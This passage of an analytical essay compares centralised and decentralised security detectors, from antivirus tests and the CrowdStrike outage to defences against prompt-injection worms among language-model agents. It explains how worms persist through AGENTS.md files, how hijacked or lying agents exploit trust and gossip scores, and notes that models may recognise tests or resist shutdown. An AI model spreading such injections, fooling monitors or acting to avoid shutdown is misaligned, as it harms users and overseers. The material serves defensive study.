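The results show how well the products work with their vendors' help. The test machines had Internet access, so detectors could query the cloud before returning a verdict. Vendors could choose the settings, and CrowdStrike's product ran at its most aggressive level. A detector might do worse offline or on its default settings.

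Several of the 16 products share detection engines. Cisco, G Data, SenseOn and VIPRE use Bitdefender's engine alongside their own features, and Norton uses Avast's. Avast and Norton had identical scores in every part of the test. The products that use Bitdefender's engine blocked between 191 and 200 web attacks, so a shared engine does not guarantee the same results. But a company that installed Bitdefender on half its machines and VIPRE on the other half would have the same engine everywhere, and a fault in it could affect every machine.

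### Shared blocklists and "immune systems" on sale

CrowdSec, a French company, runs a shared defence against malicious network addresses. Its open-source software reads the logs of the machine it protects, looks for behaviour such as repeated password guessing, and can have the address responsible blocked at once. It also reports the address to a central service, where CrowdSec compares reports from different users and distributes a blocklist. An address that attacks one user may therefore already be blocked when it tries another. Users sense, decide and respond locally, and they can write their own detection rules, but the company decides which addresses go on the shared list.

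Comparing reports makes a single false report less likely to block an innocent address, though an attacker with many fake identities could still try. Even a correct report can do harm if many people share the address, as customers of a mobile network often do. A blocklist also does little against the 10,000 visitors in the benchmark by Tavakkoli and colleagues, because none of them did enough to be worth reporting.

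Darktrace, a British company, marketed its main product as an "Enterprise Immune System". The software learns what is normal for the devices and users on a customer's network, looks for departures from it, and can interrupt unusual connections. It separates self from non-self as LISYS does, and is equally vulnerable to an intruder who is already active during training. Darktrace supplies the learning method, but much of what counts as suspicious depends on the customer's own network data. The software therefore sets its rules more locally than the other products do, though usually for a whole organisation rather than on each device.

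Neither Darktrace's nor CrowdSec's product was among the 16 in AV-Comparatives' 2026 test, so the results are no evidence for or against them. A test of malicious files and websites would also suit neither product. To judge Darktrace, a tester would need weeks of normal traffic from several organisations, including software updates and new staff, with attacks inserted at times the vendor didn't know. For CrowdSec, the most useful figures would be the share of attacking addresses already on its list when they reached a new user, and the share of listed addresses that were harmless.

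### How one update disabled millions of machines

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its detectors. More than 8 million Windows systems crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike traced the fault to February 2024, when it added a way to detect attacks that misuse communication between Windows programs.

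The definition of the new feature listed 21 pieces of information that a pattern could examine, but the program on each machine supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because every pattern used in the tests accepted any value in the 21st position, and so did the first patterns that customers received. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value there, so the detectors tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

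An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike released the new patterns without running them on a real detector or trying them on a small group of customers first. New versions of the program went through far more testing, including Microsoft's certification process. CrowdStrike describes the patterns as configuration data rather than code, but the program read them inside the kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. The program also starts early in the boot process to stop malware that does the same, which is probably why restarting did not help.

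McAfee's 2010 update made a harmless file look like a virus, whereas CrowdStrike's update crashed the machines before their detectors could classify anything. A low false-alarm rate would therefore not have helped with the CrowdStrike update. Local response would not have helped either, because every machine had its own detector and all of them received the same file.

A common-mode failure can take down every machine at once, even if each machine rarely fails. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and each detector crashes its machine on one day in 1,000. If the crashes are independent, about ten machines are down on a typical day, and the company can run with the other 9,990. If the crashes all have the same cause, all 10,000 machines fail together about once every 1,000 days. The average number of crashes is the same in both cases, so a vendor that reports only the average hides the risk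 that matters most to a hospital or an airline.

An attacker can also exploit central control. AV-Comparatives reports that in March 2026 hackers linked to Iran broke into Stryker, a medical device maker, and reset more than 200,000 of the company's devices across 79 countries at the same time. It doesn't explain how they did it, but resetting so many devices at once would be hard without access to a central management system. With that access, the attackers may not have needed to defeat the detectors one by one.

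### Updating in stages

By August 2024 CrowdStrike had corrected the mismatch, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its data, and begun to test every new pattern on a real detector. CrowdStrike also wrote in its analysis that new patterns should go to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, or "rings", with a pause after each step to look for crashes or a sudden rise in false alarms. Customers gained more control over when and where they receive new patterns.

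If CrowdStrike had stopped after a first ring containing 1% of the affected machines, the faulty file would have crashed about 80,000 machines instead of 8 million. The fault would have been easy to notice, because machines crashed soon after they received the file. A fault like McAfee's, which affected only certain versions of Windows, is harder to catch this way because the first ring might not include any machines running those versions. An attacker who controlled the updates could also program a harmful rule to do nothing until it had reached the last ring.

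Staged updates delay the newest protection for most machines. With two one-hour pauses, the last ring gets a new pattern two hours late. The pauses alone would use up all the time the ideal defence had against Code-Red in the simulations by Moore, Shannon and colleagues. Slammer would have finished spreading during the first pause. The delay would matter much less against the slow language-model worm that Guan and colleagues tested.

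Vendors could release rules at different speeds depending on what the rules do. A rule that only triggers a warning can go to everyone at once, provided the security software can read it without crashing, while a rule that deletes files or stops programs should go out in stages. During a fast outbreak, a vendor might reasonably skip a pause between stages, but it should decide beforehand who may do so and on what evidence.

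In the 2026 tests, Bitdefender's product offered a choice of update rings, and CrowdStrike's let customers install new versions of the program early. Both vendors chose the faster option for the tests. This may improve a product's score, but a hospital might prefer to wait until other customers have found any faults. Microsoft's gradual release of new detection rules follows the same principle as CrowdStrike's rings. These examples suggest that major products offer staged updating, but they do not show that vendors always use it or that the pauses are long enough.

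### Why vendors keep the rules

The table shows where each system does the four jobs.

| System | Sensing | Deciding | Responding | Setting the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's digital immune system | Local | Local for known viruses, central for new ones | Local | Central |
| CrowdStrike's Falcon | Local | Local, with cloud support | Local | Central |
| Microsoft's attack disruption | Local and in cloud services | Central | Mostly local enforcement of central orders | Central |
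| CrowdSec | Local | Local, plus a shared list | Local | Shared rules and list, which users can add to |
| Darktrace | Customer's network | Customer's network | Customer's network | Vendor's method, customer's own data |

Detectors on millions of machines already block malicious programs locally, without waiting for approval. Morris's proposal to respond "without the need for centralized oversight" is therefore realistic if it means this kind of local response. Customers can adjust a detector's sensitivity and exempt certain machines from automatic action, but the vendor still sets most of the criteria for what counts as an attack.

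Having vendors write the detection rules centrally has two advantages. A vendor can test a new pattern on far more harmless software than any one customer has, which matters when false alarms must be extremely rare. It can also learn from an attack on one customer and protect the rest before it reaches them. Detectors that wrote their own rules would lose both advantages unless they shared what they learned and had another way to test it. LISYS came close to this, but only in simulations, and it still relied on a person to confirm its alarms. A detector that writes its own rules on each of a billion devices would depart much further from current practice than one that acts on its own.

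## Detectors among language-model agents

Commercial security products look mainly for malicious programs and suspicious behaviour on machines, but an attack can also pass between language-model agents as ordinary text. Suppose that in the opening case a second agent reads the first one's summaries and places orders. If the poisoned document tells the first agent to copy the hidden instruction into every summary, the second agent also reads that instruction and may obey it.

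This can happen because a language model receives its owner's instructions, outside documents and messages from other agents as one stretch of text. Models generally give priority to the owner's instructions, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes, but a well-designed injection can still override them. To spread, the injection has to get the agent to repeat it where another agent will read it.

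### From one agent to the next

Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in 2024. *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024) describes Morris II as the first worm to target groups of cooperating agents. Cohen and colleagues, who created it, simulated a company's email system in which each mail program had a language model that could look up earlier emails. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), the worm's text caused a chain of thefts of confidential data, though its success depended on the model and on how the program retrieved earlier emails. The same paper reports that in 2024 Lee and Tiwari got groups of GPT-4o agents to take harmful actions, such as sending out data or writing scams, more than 80% of the time.

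Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compares each email the model writes with the earlier emails in the chain. A worm that copies itself word for word repeats text from an earlier email, so a local detector can find it using only one agent's traffic. But agents often have good reasons to quote what they have read, and an attacker could tell the model to reword the worm's instruction each time.

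Newer attacks persist after a conversation ends. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes one that gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into AGENTS.md, a file that the agent's software loads at the start of every session and the model treats as authoritative. From then on, the infected agent adds the worm's full text to its replies and to messages in shared channels. If another agent refuses to adopt the worm, the infected agent can try again with a different request. If attempts were independent, an agent that complied with 20% of them would have an 89% chance of complying at least once in ten attempts.

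*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports a worm that uses such files to spread between agents on different production software, without anyone clicking anything. It also finds that reading a file can be more dangerous for an agent than writing one. Security rules traditionally focus on preventing unauthorised writing, but a language model can receive new instructions just by reading. A restart like the one TNO's Lymphocyte triggers would remove this kind of infection only if it also restored a clean copy of the file.

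### Scoring other agents

In *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026) give each agent a detector to judge the agents it works with. The detector extracts three signals from evidence in every interaction, such as the text of a reply, its delay and the other agent's use of software interfaces. The safe signal measures normal or helpful behaviour, the danger signal measures unexpected trouble such as nonsensical output, and the third measures resemblance to known attacks, including prompt injection.

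The detector adds up the signals separately for each of the other agents. Once the combined total passes a threshold, it calculates a danger score

k = (D + P − S) / (D + P + S)

where D, P and S are the weighted totals for danger, known attacks and safety. It then starts again from zero. The score ranges from −1 (entirely safe) to 1 (entirely dangerous), and totals of 50, 10 and 20 would give 0.5.

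The score adapts the dendritic cell algorithm, with one clear improvement. The original could flag a backup program just because it was active while another program did harm, but here each agent's totals include only interactions with that agent. Safe signals can still cancel dangerous ones. For example, if an infected agent sends nine ordinary messages with a safe signal of 10 each and one poisoned message with a danger signal of 40, k is −0.38 with equal weights, and the detector classifies the whole period as safe.

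The detector uses the danger score, k, to update its trust in the other agent. It keeps separate totals of good evidence, α, and bad evidence, β, and calculates trust as α/(α + β). After each score it adds σ(−ck) to α and σ(ck) to β, where c is a scaling factor and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). A high score therefore adds almost entirely to the bad evidence.

The agent then uses trust to weigh possible actions, subtracting a penalty from each action's expected benefit. In the simplest version, the penalty is λk(1 − trust), where k is positive and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The response is graded, so the agent can avoid risky dealings with a suspect colleague without shutting it down.

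### A good record that lasts too long

The two amounts the detector adds always sum to one, so each update adds one unit of evidence, however dangerous the behaviour. Suppose an agent has 100 good units and 5 bad ones, which gives it a trust of 0.95. It then reads a poisoned document and gets the maximum danger score ten times in a row. With c at 5, each score adds 0.993 bad units and 0.007 good ones. After ten scores, its trust is still 0.87, and it would take 97 in total to bring its trust below 0.5. A newcomer with one unit of each kind would drop to 0.09 after ten.

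The penalty also favours the old agent. At a trust of 0.87, the maximum danger score produces only 13% of the full penalty, compared with 91% for the newcomer. Darabi and colleagues intend a good record to soften the effect of isolated anomalies, which is sensible if an agent makes an occasional mistake. But a hijacked agent built its record before it had the attacker's instructions, so the record is little help in predicting what the agent will do next, and an attacker would do best to hijack the agents with the longest records.

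The researchers acknowledge that evidence accumulates indefinitely and suggest letting it decay over time. If both totals shrank by 10% before every update, they would settle at a combined ten units. An agent with the same initial trust of 0.95 would then fall below 0.5 after seven maximum danger scores. But bad evidence would also fade. After ten maximum danger scores, 19 entirely safe ones would bring the agent's trust back above 0.9.

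### A colleague that lies

An agent has no evidence of its own about agents it has never worked with, so Darabi and colleagues add a gossip protocol. Each agent keeps a table of reputations. At regular intervals, it picks another agent at random and averages that agent's table with its own, usually giving both equal weight.

This averaging is vulnerable to lies. If an agent rates a malicious colleague at 0.1 and the colleague claims a rating of 1 for itself, one exchange raises the rating to 0.55 and a second to 0.775. A liar can also lower the ratings of honest agents. Suppose one agent in a group of ten always reports 0 for a certain honest agent. In each round, every other agent has a one-in-nine chance of picking the liar, which halves its rating of the victim. The victim's average rating therefore falls by one eighteenth of its value per round, from 0.95 to 0.40 after 15 rounds.

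Direct experience limits the damage from false gossip, because an agent replaces gossip about another agent with its own trust score whenever the two work together. False gossip lasts longest about agents it rarely works with, which are the ones it most needs gossip about. The formulas also don't make clear how reputation affects an agent's choices, because the penalty depends on the agent's own trust score.

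A simple improvement would be to give less weight to tables from distrusted colleagues. If an agent multiplied the usual weight by its trust in the sender, a liar trusted at 0.1 could lower the victim's rating from 0.95 to only 0.90 in one exchange. But the hijacked agent from the earlier example, which is still trusted at 0.87, could lower it to 0.54.

### Learning through a central server

The detectors extract their three signals with a shared model, which improves through federated learning. Each agent works out a change to the model from its own private records, and a central server combines the changes and sends out a new version. The agents encrypt their changes so that the server can add them up and decrypt only the total. Sensing, deciding and responding are therefore local, but the criteria for danger come partly from the central server.

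Protecting privacy this way makes sabotage harder to trace. If a captured agent submits a harmful change, a server that decrypts only the total can't identify the sender. Darabi and colleagues expect a poor reputation to reduce such an agent's influence, but their formula gives every contribution the same weight.

The agents also label their own training examples. They label an interaction harmful if poor results follow it or if it causes a sharp drop in trust, especially when gossip confirms the drop. False gossip could therefore train the shared model to treat harmless behaviour as dangerous, and the error would then spread to every agent.

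### How the framework performed

Darabi and colleagues compared their framework with four other ways to organise a group of agents. With GPT-4o, it scored 88.5 out of 100 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while the next best, H-MAS and AutoAgents, scored 82.6 and 81.2. On mathematical word problems, it scored 72.9, compared with 62.3 and 60.7 for the same two. It came first on all four sets of tasks with all ten language models. These tests measure ordinary work, so they suggest that the detectors do not interfere with it, but they do not show which part of the framework improved the results.

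In one test, the researchers altered messages at random, with a probability of 20%, by swapping words or inserting negations. With GPT-4o, the framework's score fell by 4.8%, and it recovered 93.4% of that loss. H-MAS's score fell by 21.6%, and it recovered 19.3%. Random errors are a mild test because an attacker would choose the words that do the most harm.

Another test replaced one agent with a malicious one that tried to mislead the rest. The table shows the results for three versions of the framework with GPT-4o.

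| Version | Runs in which it identified the malicious agent | Runs in which the malicious agent steered the group |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 18% | 65.4% |
| Agents' own trust scores | 73% | 15.2% |
| Own trust scores and gossip | 94% | 1.5% |

The agents' own experience accounted for most of the improvement, but gossip also helped. The paper describes a malicious agent that misleads others about their task, but not one that sends false reputations, so this result does not contradict the calculation about lying. The paper leaves collusion between malicious agents to future work. It also does not report how often the framework flagged honest agents, so the 94% could come with many false alarms.

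Some of the published figures are puzzling. The paper reports the same 4.8% loss and 93.4% recovery for the altered messages and for the malicious agent, although these were different tests. In a cooking game that requires teamwork, all eight non-zero GPT-3.5 results for an unprotected group with a faulty agent are 60% of the results without one, to the last decimal place. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and the paper does not explain it. The framework's apparent advantage over an unprotected group in that game is therefore weak evidence until somebody repeats the test.

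### Excluding the lowest-ranked agents

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, studied groups of agents that debate a question for several rounds and then vote on the answer. A malicious agent argues for a wrong answer. Selected agents each carry a detector, a small language model that scores every contribution to the debate. After each round, the detector ranks the agents and blacklists the lowest k, a number the designer sets. Each detector decides only for its own host, which ignores the blacklisted agents for the rest of the debate. Agents that have not blacklisted them can still communicate with them.

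Feng and Pan trained the detector on more than 100,000 pairs of good and misleading contributions from simulated attacks. They tested it on groups of eight agents, three of them malicious, using six sets of questions and six kinds of attack, three of which were not in the training data.

The groups recovered much of their accuracy. Against an attack that relied on persuasion, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round. Against the three new attacks, which were the most effective, it reached 83–88%. Groups without an attacker scored 97–98%. The detectors made debates about 5% longer, though Feng and Pan note that the extra computation grows with the square of the number of agents.

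In the detailed results, the detectors classified 85.9–92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the questions. They flagged 8–13% of honest agents and missed 9–14% of malicious ones, so the detection rate was lower than the abstract's figure of close to 100% within two rounds. The two existing defences that Feng and Pan used for comparison classified 68–79% of agents correctly.

Base rates are again a problem. With three malicious agents in eight, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% give a precision of 84%. If one agent in 1,000 were malicious, precision would be under 1%. The ranking method makes this worse because, even in a debate without malicious agents, each detector would exclude at least k honest ones after the first round. Feng and Pan prefer a relative ranking because the credibility of a statement depends on its context, but excluding only agents below a minimum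 score would spare some honest ones.

The detector also looks for wrong answers, which are not always a sign of an attack. It was trained on questions with known answers, and the labels depended on whether an agent's final answer was correct, so an honest agent that makes mistakes resembles a malicious one. The agent in the opening case could perfectly summarise a supplier's document while sending out the customer table, and the detector would probably give the summary a high score.

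### Vaccines and their cost

Agents can also be prepared before an attack. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested "vaccines" made of false memories. One kind gives each agent a memory of safely refusing a malicious request. Another, called "active", also gives it a memory of warning the other agents.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports results from a test in a simulated chemical research facility with seven agents. An attacker controlled one of them and tried to spread instructions that would lead to an explosion.

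| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless but unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The last column measures cooperation. An agent that refused every strange request would be very safe, but other agents could not rely on it for unusual work. These figures show no loss of cooperation from either vaccine, although Peigné and colleagues conclude that their defences tended to reduce it. They also tested general safety instructions, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that the vaccines preserved both security and helpfulness better than the instructions did. Much of the loss of cooperation may therefore have come from the instructions.

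The gain in safety could be smaller than it looks. The three percentages match 23, 25 and 27 successes in 30 runs. If each defence had only 30 runs, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. Even with the better vaccine, one run in ten ended in an explosion, which a real laboratory could not accept. A fixed limit on temperature or pressure that no agent could change would be a more reliable last defence.

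### A cure that spreads like the infection

These vaccines have to reach every agent beforehand. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead protects a whole group by changing only a few of its agents. It defends against Agent Smith (Gu and colleagues, 2024), an attack on agents that can process images as well as text. In each round of the simulation, agents pair up at random, and one agent in each pair picks an image from its album and asks the other about it. The attacker subtly alters an image so that the software that picks images strongly prefers it and the agents produce harmful answers. An agent that receives the image stores it and is then likely to send it to another agent.

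If r is the share of infected agents, it changes at the rate

βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

where β is the chance that an infected agent infects the partner it questions and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The 2 is there because only half the agents ask questions in each round. The infection dies out if β is less than 2γ, which is another form of the containment condition (R below 1). If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, it settles at 75% of the agents.

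A Cowpox agent has an inspector, a language model that checks the agent's own answers for harmful content. When the inspector finds some, the agent makes a "cure" by altering either the infected image or a harmless one. The picking software ranks the cure slightly above the infected image, but the cure leads to normal answers. Other agents then choose the cure and pass it on, as they did with the infection. An agent with the cure in its album is protected until it deletes the cure.

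Wu and colleagues simulated attacks on a group of 128 agents. Without Cowpox, at least 99% of the agents were infected at the peak. When four of the agents had Cowpox, the peak was between 55% and 78%, depending on the version of the attack, and by round 50 no more than about 3% were still infected. Increasing the number of Cowpox agents to 16 reduced the peak to about 40%.

By round 32, between 84% and 92% of the agents had been infected at least once, so the cure came too late for most of them. Temporary infection may be acceptable if the only harm is a few rounds of bad answers. But if each infected agent sent out its customer records, the group would lose almost all of its records before it recovered. The Cowpox agents act only after the infection reaches them, so adding more of them or spreading the cure faster would help this design more than improving the cure itself.

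The inspector didn't have to be very accurate. It classified 84.7% of answers correctly after one turn of conversation, with 2.8% false alarms and 12.5% misses. These figures add up to 100%, so the errors appear to be shares of all answers. If half the answers were harmful, the inspector would have flagged 5.6% of harmless answers and missed 25% of harmful ones. Wu and colleagues explain that Cowpox tolerates misses because an infected image usually reaches a Cowpox agent several times. It tolerates false alarms because only a few agents have inspectors.

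In a further test, an attacker altered the cure into a new infection, which the researchers released at round 65. At its peak, it infected far fewer agents than the first infection had. Wu and colleagues argue that the defender has an easier task because a cure only has to get the picking software to select it, while an infection also has to cause harmful answers.

This advantage depends on the software letting an altered image win so easily. An operator who made the software reject images with suspiciously high scores might stop the infection, but would also stop the cure. Wu and colleagues note that the cures can make conversations monotonous, and they tested only one kind of group. Their results may not hold for other kinds. *architecture matters for multi agent security* varied agents' roles, connections and memory in tests with six models, and found that the safest arrangement of connections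 in one setting was the riskiest in another.

Shen and colleagues include the exchange of vaccines in a proposed architecture with six layers:

- Secure hardware proves each agent's identity.
- Barriers isolate risky operations before the model processes anything.
- Fixed rules and checks respond quickly to known attacks.
- The agent develops new vaccines against unfamiliar attacks.
- Audits check the messages and trust relationships between agents.
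- Agents share successful vaccines with each other.

A vaccine might be a new rule or a small change to the model itself. Agents would share each vaccine with an expiry date and a signature proving its origin. The signature would stop outsiders from distributing fake vaccines, but a harmful vaccine from a genuine agent would also have a valid signature. Shen and colleagues propose this architecture but report no experiments with it.

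### Agents and detectors with the same blind spots

All the agents in the Cowpox simulation used the same model, which Wu and colleagues say makes a group more vulnerable to this attack. An attacker with full access to just one agent can design an image that works on all the others. Forrest and colleagues' argument for using different patterns at different sites therefore also applies to language models.

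Suppose that in a group with a single model, each infected agent infects three others, so R is 3. The company then divides the agents equally among four models and lets them mix freely. If the injection works on only one model, R falls to 0.75 and the infection dies out. But if it works on each of the other models a fraction t as often, then

R = 3 × (1/4 + 3t/4)

which is below 1 only if t is less than 1/9. Mixing models therefore contains this infection only if at most about 11% of its power carries over from one model to another. Prompt injection may carry over better than that, because it exploits a willingness to follow instructions that all these models need for their work. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* crossed between different agent software, but that isn't a measurement of t, since different software can run the same model.

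Detectors can also share blind spots with one another. Feng and Pan expect "independent detectors" to catch gradual manipulation, but their detectors are all copies of the same trained model, so using five adds little over using one. That model had additional training, but it comes from the same family, Qwen2.5, as the honest debaters' model.

Wu and colleagues also tested the Cowpox inspector over three turns of conversation, counting an image as harmful if the inspector flagged any of the three. The paper doesn't give the mix of harmful and harmless cases, so the error rates can only be estimated roughly. Assuming half the cases were harmful, the miss rate fell from 25% to 6%, whereas independent errors would have reduced it to 1.6%. The false-alarm rate rose from 5.6% to 15.8%, almost exactly what independent errors would produce. The inspector's false alarms were therefore close to random,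 while some attacks got past it repeatedly. This is the worse combination for a defender, because repeated checks add about as many false alarms as independent checks would but catch fewer of the missed attacks.

A detector that uses the same model as the agent it guards could have a similar problem. Suppose an agent obeys 10% of injections and its detector misses 10% of them. If the failures are independent, 1% of injections succeed without an alarm, but if the detector misses exactly the injections that the agent obeys, 10% do. Wu and colleagues used the agents' own model as the inspector to keep the system simple, and suggest that a real defender could use a specialised one.

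None of these experiments compared a mixed group with a uniform one. Darabi and colleagues tested ten models but used only GPT-4o in their trust experiment. A direct test would run the same attacks on a group of detectors that all use one model and on a group that uses several, then count the attacks that every detector in each group missed. The detectors would need similar individual detection rates, since otherwise the mixed group might do better just because it included a better detector.

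A company can get some diversity among its detectors without a second language model. Cohen and colleagues' filter only compares texts, and Podala Narasimha's kernel rule only checks which file a process opens. Both miss many attacks, but injected instructions can't make either one ignore what it detects.

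## What "without central oversight" can mean

Morris's detectors would respond "without the need for centralized oversight", which could mean three things. The detectors could act without central approval for each response. There could be no place from which anyone can monitor all the machines. Or there could be no authority that writes the detectors' rules, repairs faulty detectors and switches them off. A company can accept one of these and reject the others. KAUST's project outline treats decentralisation as a continuum, in which monitoring, decisions and responses can each move part of the way from the centre to the edge.

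Acting without approval is the easiest meaning to justify, and endpoint protection already does it. An analyst is too slow to stop a worm like Slammer, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. A detector that needs no approval also keeps working when an attacker cuts its connection to headquarters.

The best argument for no central view is privacy. A store of every agent's messages and every employee's activity could attract thieves and tempt employers to monitor their staff. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI agents that act on their own initiative, recommends consent, limits on how long records are kept, and narrow rights to audit them. Without these safeguards, making an agent accountable to one party could let that party spy on another. Detectors can still pool weak evidence through gossip, but nobody can later search the original records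 for evidence the detectors didn't share.

CrowdStrike's faulty file is a strong argument against central control of rules. If every hospital had written its own rules, a mistake like this would have affected only one hospital, though each would have had to discover and test every new pattern itself.

### The argument for removing the centre

Someone who wants to drop all three kinds of central control could argue from four premises:

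1. A centre is a single point of failure.
2. Local detectors catch enough attacks on their own.
3. Their errors are independent, so other detectors will stop an attack that gets past one of them.
4. Nobody needs to correct the detectors once they are running.

If all four were true, a centre would add a weakness and nothing else.

Losing the centre is a disaster only if the detectors stop working without it, and detectors that store their rules on disk keep working. The mass reset of Stryker's devices suggests that an attacker who takes over the centre does more damage than one who destroys it. The first premise is therefore partly true, and it is the only one of the four that holds up well.

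Local detectors don't catch enough. The commercial products in AV-Comparatives' test let too many attacks through the first phase to contain a worm like Slammer, and separate detectors would rarely flag a theft divided among 100 agents.

A company also cannot assume that its detectors' errors are independent, as the two prompt-injection detectors with matching scores in Liu's study show. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, found an overlap even between very different methods. Four fixed text patterns caught 130 of 500 attacks, but a language model, Gemma 4 12B, caught all of those too, so adding the patterns to the model produced only 27 new false alarms. With a more cautious model, Qwen3 8B, the patterns and a simple check on behaviour did add 59 detections. A company therefore has to measure the overlap for each combination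 it wants to use.

Detectors also need correction, as McAfee's faulty update showed, and even LISYS relied on an operator to confirm its alarms.

The remaining argument supports backup centres and detectors that can act when they are cut off, but not detectors that nobody can inspect or change.

### An immune system for a society of AIs

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese research group, has a much more detailed plan than Morris's. It comes from the group's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, led by Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo. The chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes AI systems that would monitor one another throughout society and neutralise dangerous agents within 15 to 30 seconds.

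The system would have four layers. Edge sensors would monitor each agent's logs and use of computing resources and report to local guardians, which could immediately isolate or slow a process. Cases that need broader judgement would go to regional hubs, where thousands of nodes would reach a joint decision in one to three seconds even if attackers controlled some of them. At the top, a global layer would combine evidence from the whole system and update policy.

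People would gradually give up their role in decisions. In 2026 and 2027, the system would only detect threats and recommend responses. From 2027 to 2032, it would handle known threats by itself and involve people in new ones. Between 2032 and 2035, it would become almost fully autonomous and watch for catastrophic actions by people as well as AIs.

Even then, the system would have a centre. Its global layer would have a wider view than any company's security team has today and would send instructions to the other layers. ALIGN calls for many countries to take part and for regional hubs in politically diverse places, but the overview doesn't explain who would control the global layer.

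ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* gives "pursuit failure", people's inability to keep up with AI, as one of two reasons for the plan. Errors can spread through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice after ten minutes and can act only after thirty minutes. Competition adds to the problem because an organisation that slows down for safety loses ground to its rivals.

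The other reason is "imposed failure", meaning that human values no longer work as an outside standard for AI. Models can recognise tests, memorise the answers and exceed what the tests can measure. The group also relies on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can fully explain, predict or control a sufficiently complex AI. The group accepts this conclusion but replies that Yampolskiy assumes a human monitor. AI monitors, it argues, would be much faster and would only have to notice abnormal behaviour, not understand what an agent intended.

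ALIGN therefore proposes that standards of behaviour should emerge from the interaction of AIs with each other and with people. It argues that AIs share an interest in a stable society and in their own survival, whatever else they want, so they would have less reason to evade norms that protect both. It also expects digital beings to compete less than animals do, because they can copy knowledge with almost no effort. ALIGN concedes that people might not find the resulting standards acceptable, and claims only to improve the odds.

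### Where the plan is weakest

Much of the evidence for "imposed failure" comes from tests of ability. A model that scores 91% on a general knowledge test may have outgrown the test, but a company can still forbid it to copy the customer table. The evidence that models behave differently during tests is more relevant and is a good reason to monitor agents in real use, but human standards can guide that monitoring too.

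A shared interest in survival could also lead agents to adopt standards that are bad for people. If an engineer shuts down an agent that works poorly, other agents trying to avoid shutdown might classify the engineer's action as dangerous. This would matter most in the last phase of the plan, when the system monitors people and few people are still involved in decisions.

ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* records a related question from Kazuya Saginawa, chief executive of the data science company bitgrit and a supporter of the plan. At a discussion in July 2025, Saginawa asked how an AI society with diverse beliefs would decide what counts as deviant. Yamakawa replied that disagreements about facts should shrink as evidence accumulates, while disagreements about values need higher-level rules that let different values coexist. This leaves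 open who writes those rules. The speakers also discussed how to monitor AI developed abroad when outsiders can't inspect it, and stressed the importance of domestic data centres.

The target response time of 15 to 30 seconds is untested, and ALIGN's example suggests that it is too slow. If errors spread exponentially and reach 50 systems in 30 seconds, each affected system affects another about every eight seconds. With a response after 15 seconds, each would affect about two others (R is about 2), even if the sensors miss nothing. If the errors took a minute to reach 50 systems, a 15-second response would only just contain them, and a 30-second response would not. The target would be more than fast enough for the language-model worm that Guan and colleagues tested, which spread over days.

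The plan also reserves the most serious threats for human judgement, but few people could judge such a case properly within 30 seconds. Either the target excludes these cases, or people would mostly be confirming what the system had already done.

A system without central oversight also needs some way to check its monitors. ALIGN relies on having many of them, since an AI might deceive one but would find it exponentially harder to deceive all of them at once. It also calls for monitors with more computing resources than the agents they watch. Having many monitors helps much less if they share a weakness, as copies of one model would.

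Monitors that communicate may also become more alike. At the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Yusuke Hayashi described simulations in which language models with conflicting opinions tended to neutralise each other's views. That might help AIs cooperate, but a monitor that is right when the others are wrong should not change its assessment.

ALIGN's first test of the plan was the Detection Challenge, a competition with $3,000 in prizes that ran in April and May 2026. The group's overview describes three stages, in which entrants would look for collusion among agents assessing insurance. The agents would first agree openly to cheat, then use code words, and finally form cartels. The rules published by bitgrit (2026), which hosted the competition, describe a simpler task. Entrants had to train a model that could label each conversation between agents as harmful or harmless and run on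 a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

According to the competition's announcement, ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System* (2026), harmful intent would be hidden in ordinary-looking exchanges, and coordination that benefited everyone, including people, counted as harmless. This is a sensible test for an edge sensor, but people defined the standards, so it couldn't show whether good standards emerge among AIs. It also didn't test responses, joint decisions or the time limit. The organisers planned to announce the winners on 30 June 2026, but no detection or false-alarm rates appear to be public.

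### A coordinator and an off switch

Gosmar and Dahl deliberately keep a central authority in their design. "Sentinel Agents" read the messages that other agents exchange in a shared conversation and report suspicious ones to a Coordinator, which sets the rules and can quarantine an agent or revoke its access. Gosmar and Dahl argue that an individual agent can't detect collusion because it has access to only part of a conversation.

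So far they have tested only the detectors, using 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages written by another language model. Gemma 4 caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless messages. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, and a Coordinator that quarantined every suspect would isolate mostly innocent agents. The test didn't cover collusion, which is one of the main reasons for giving the Sentinels a shared view. Gemma took an average of 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, which is acceptable for a monitor that only reads along but too slow for approving every message in a live conversation.

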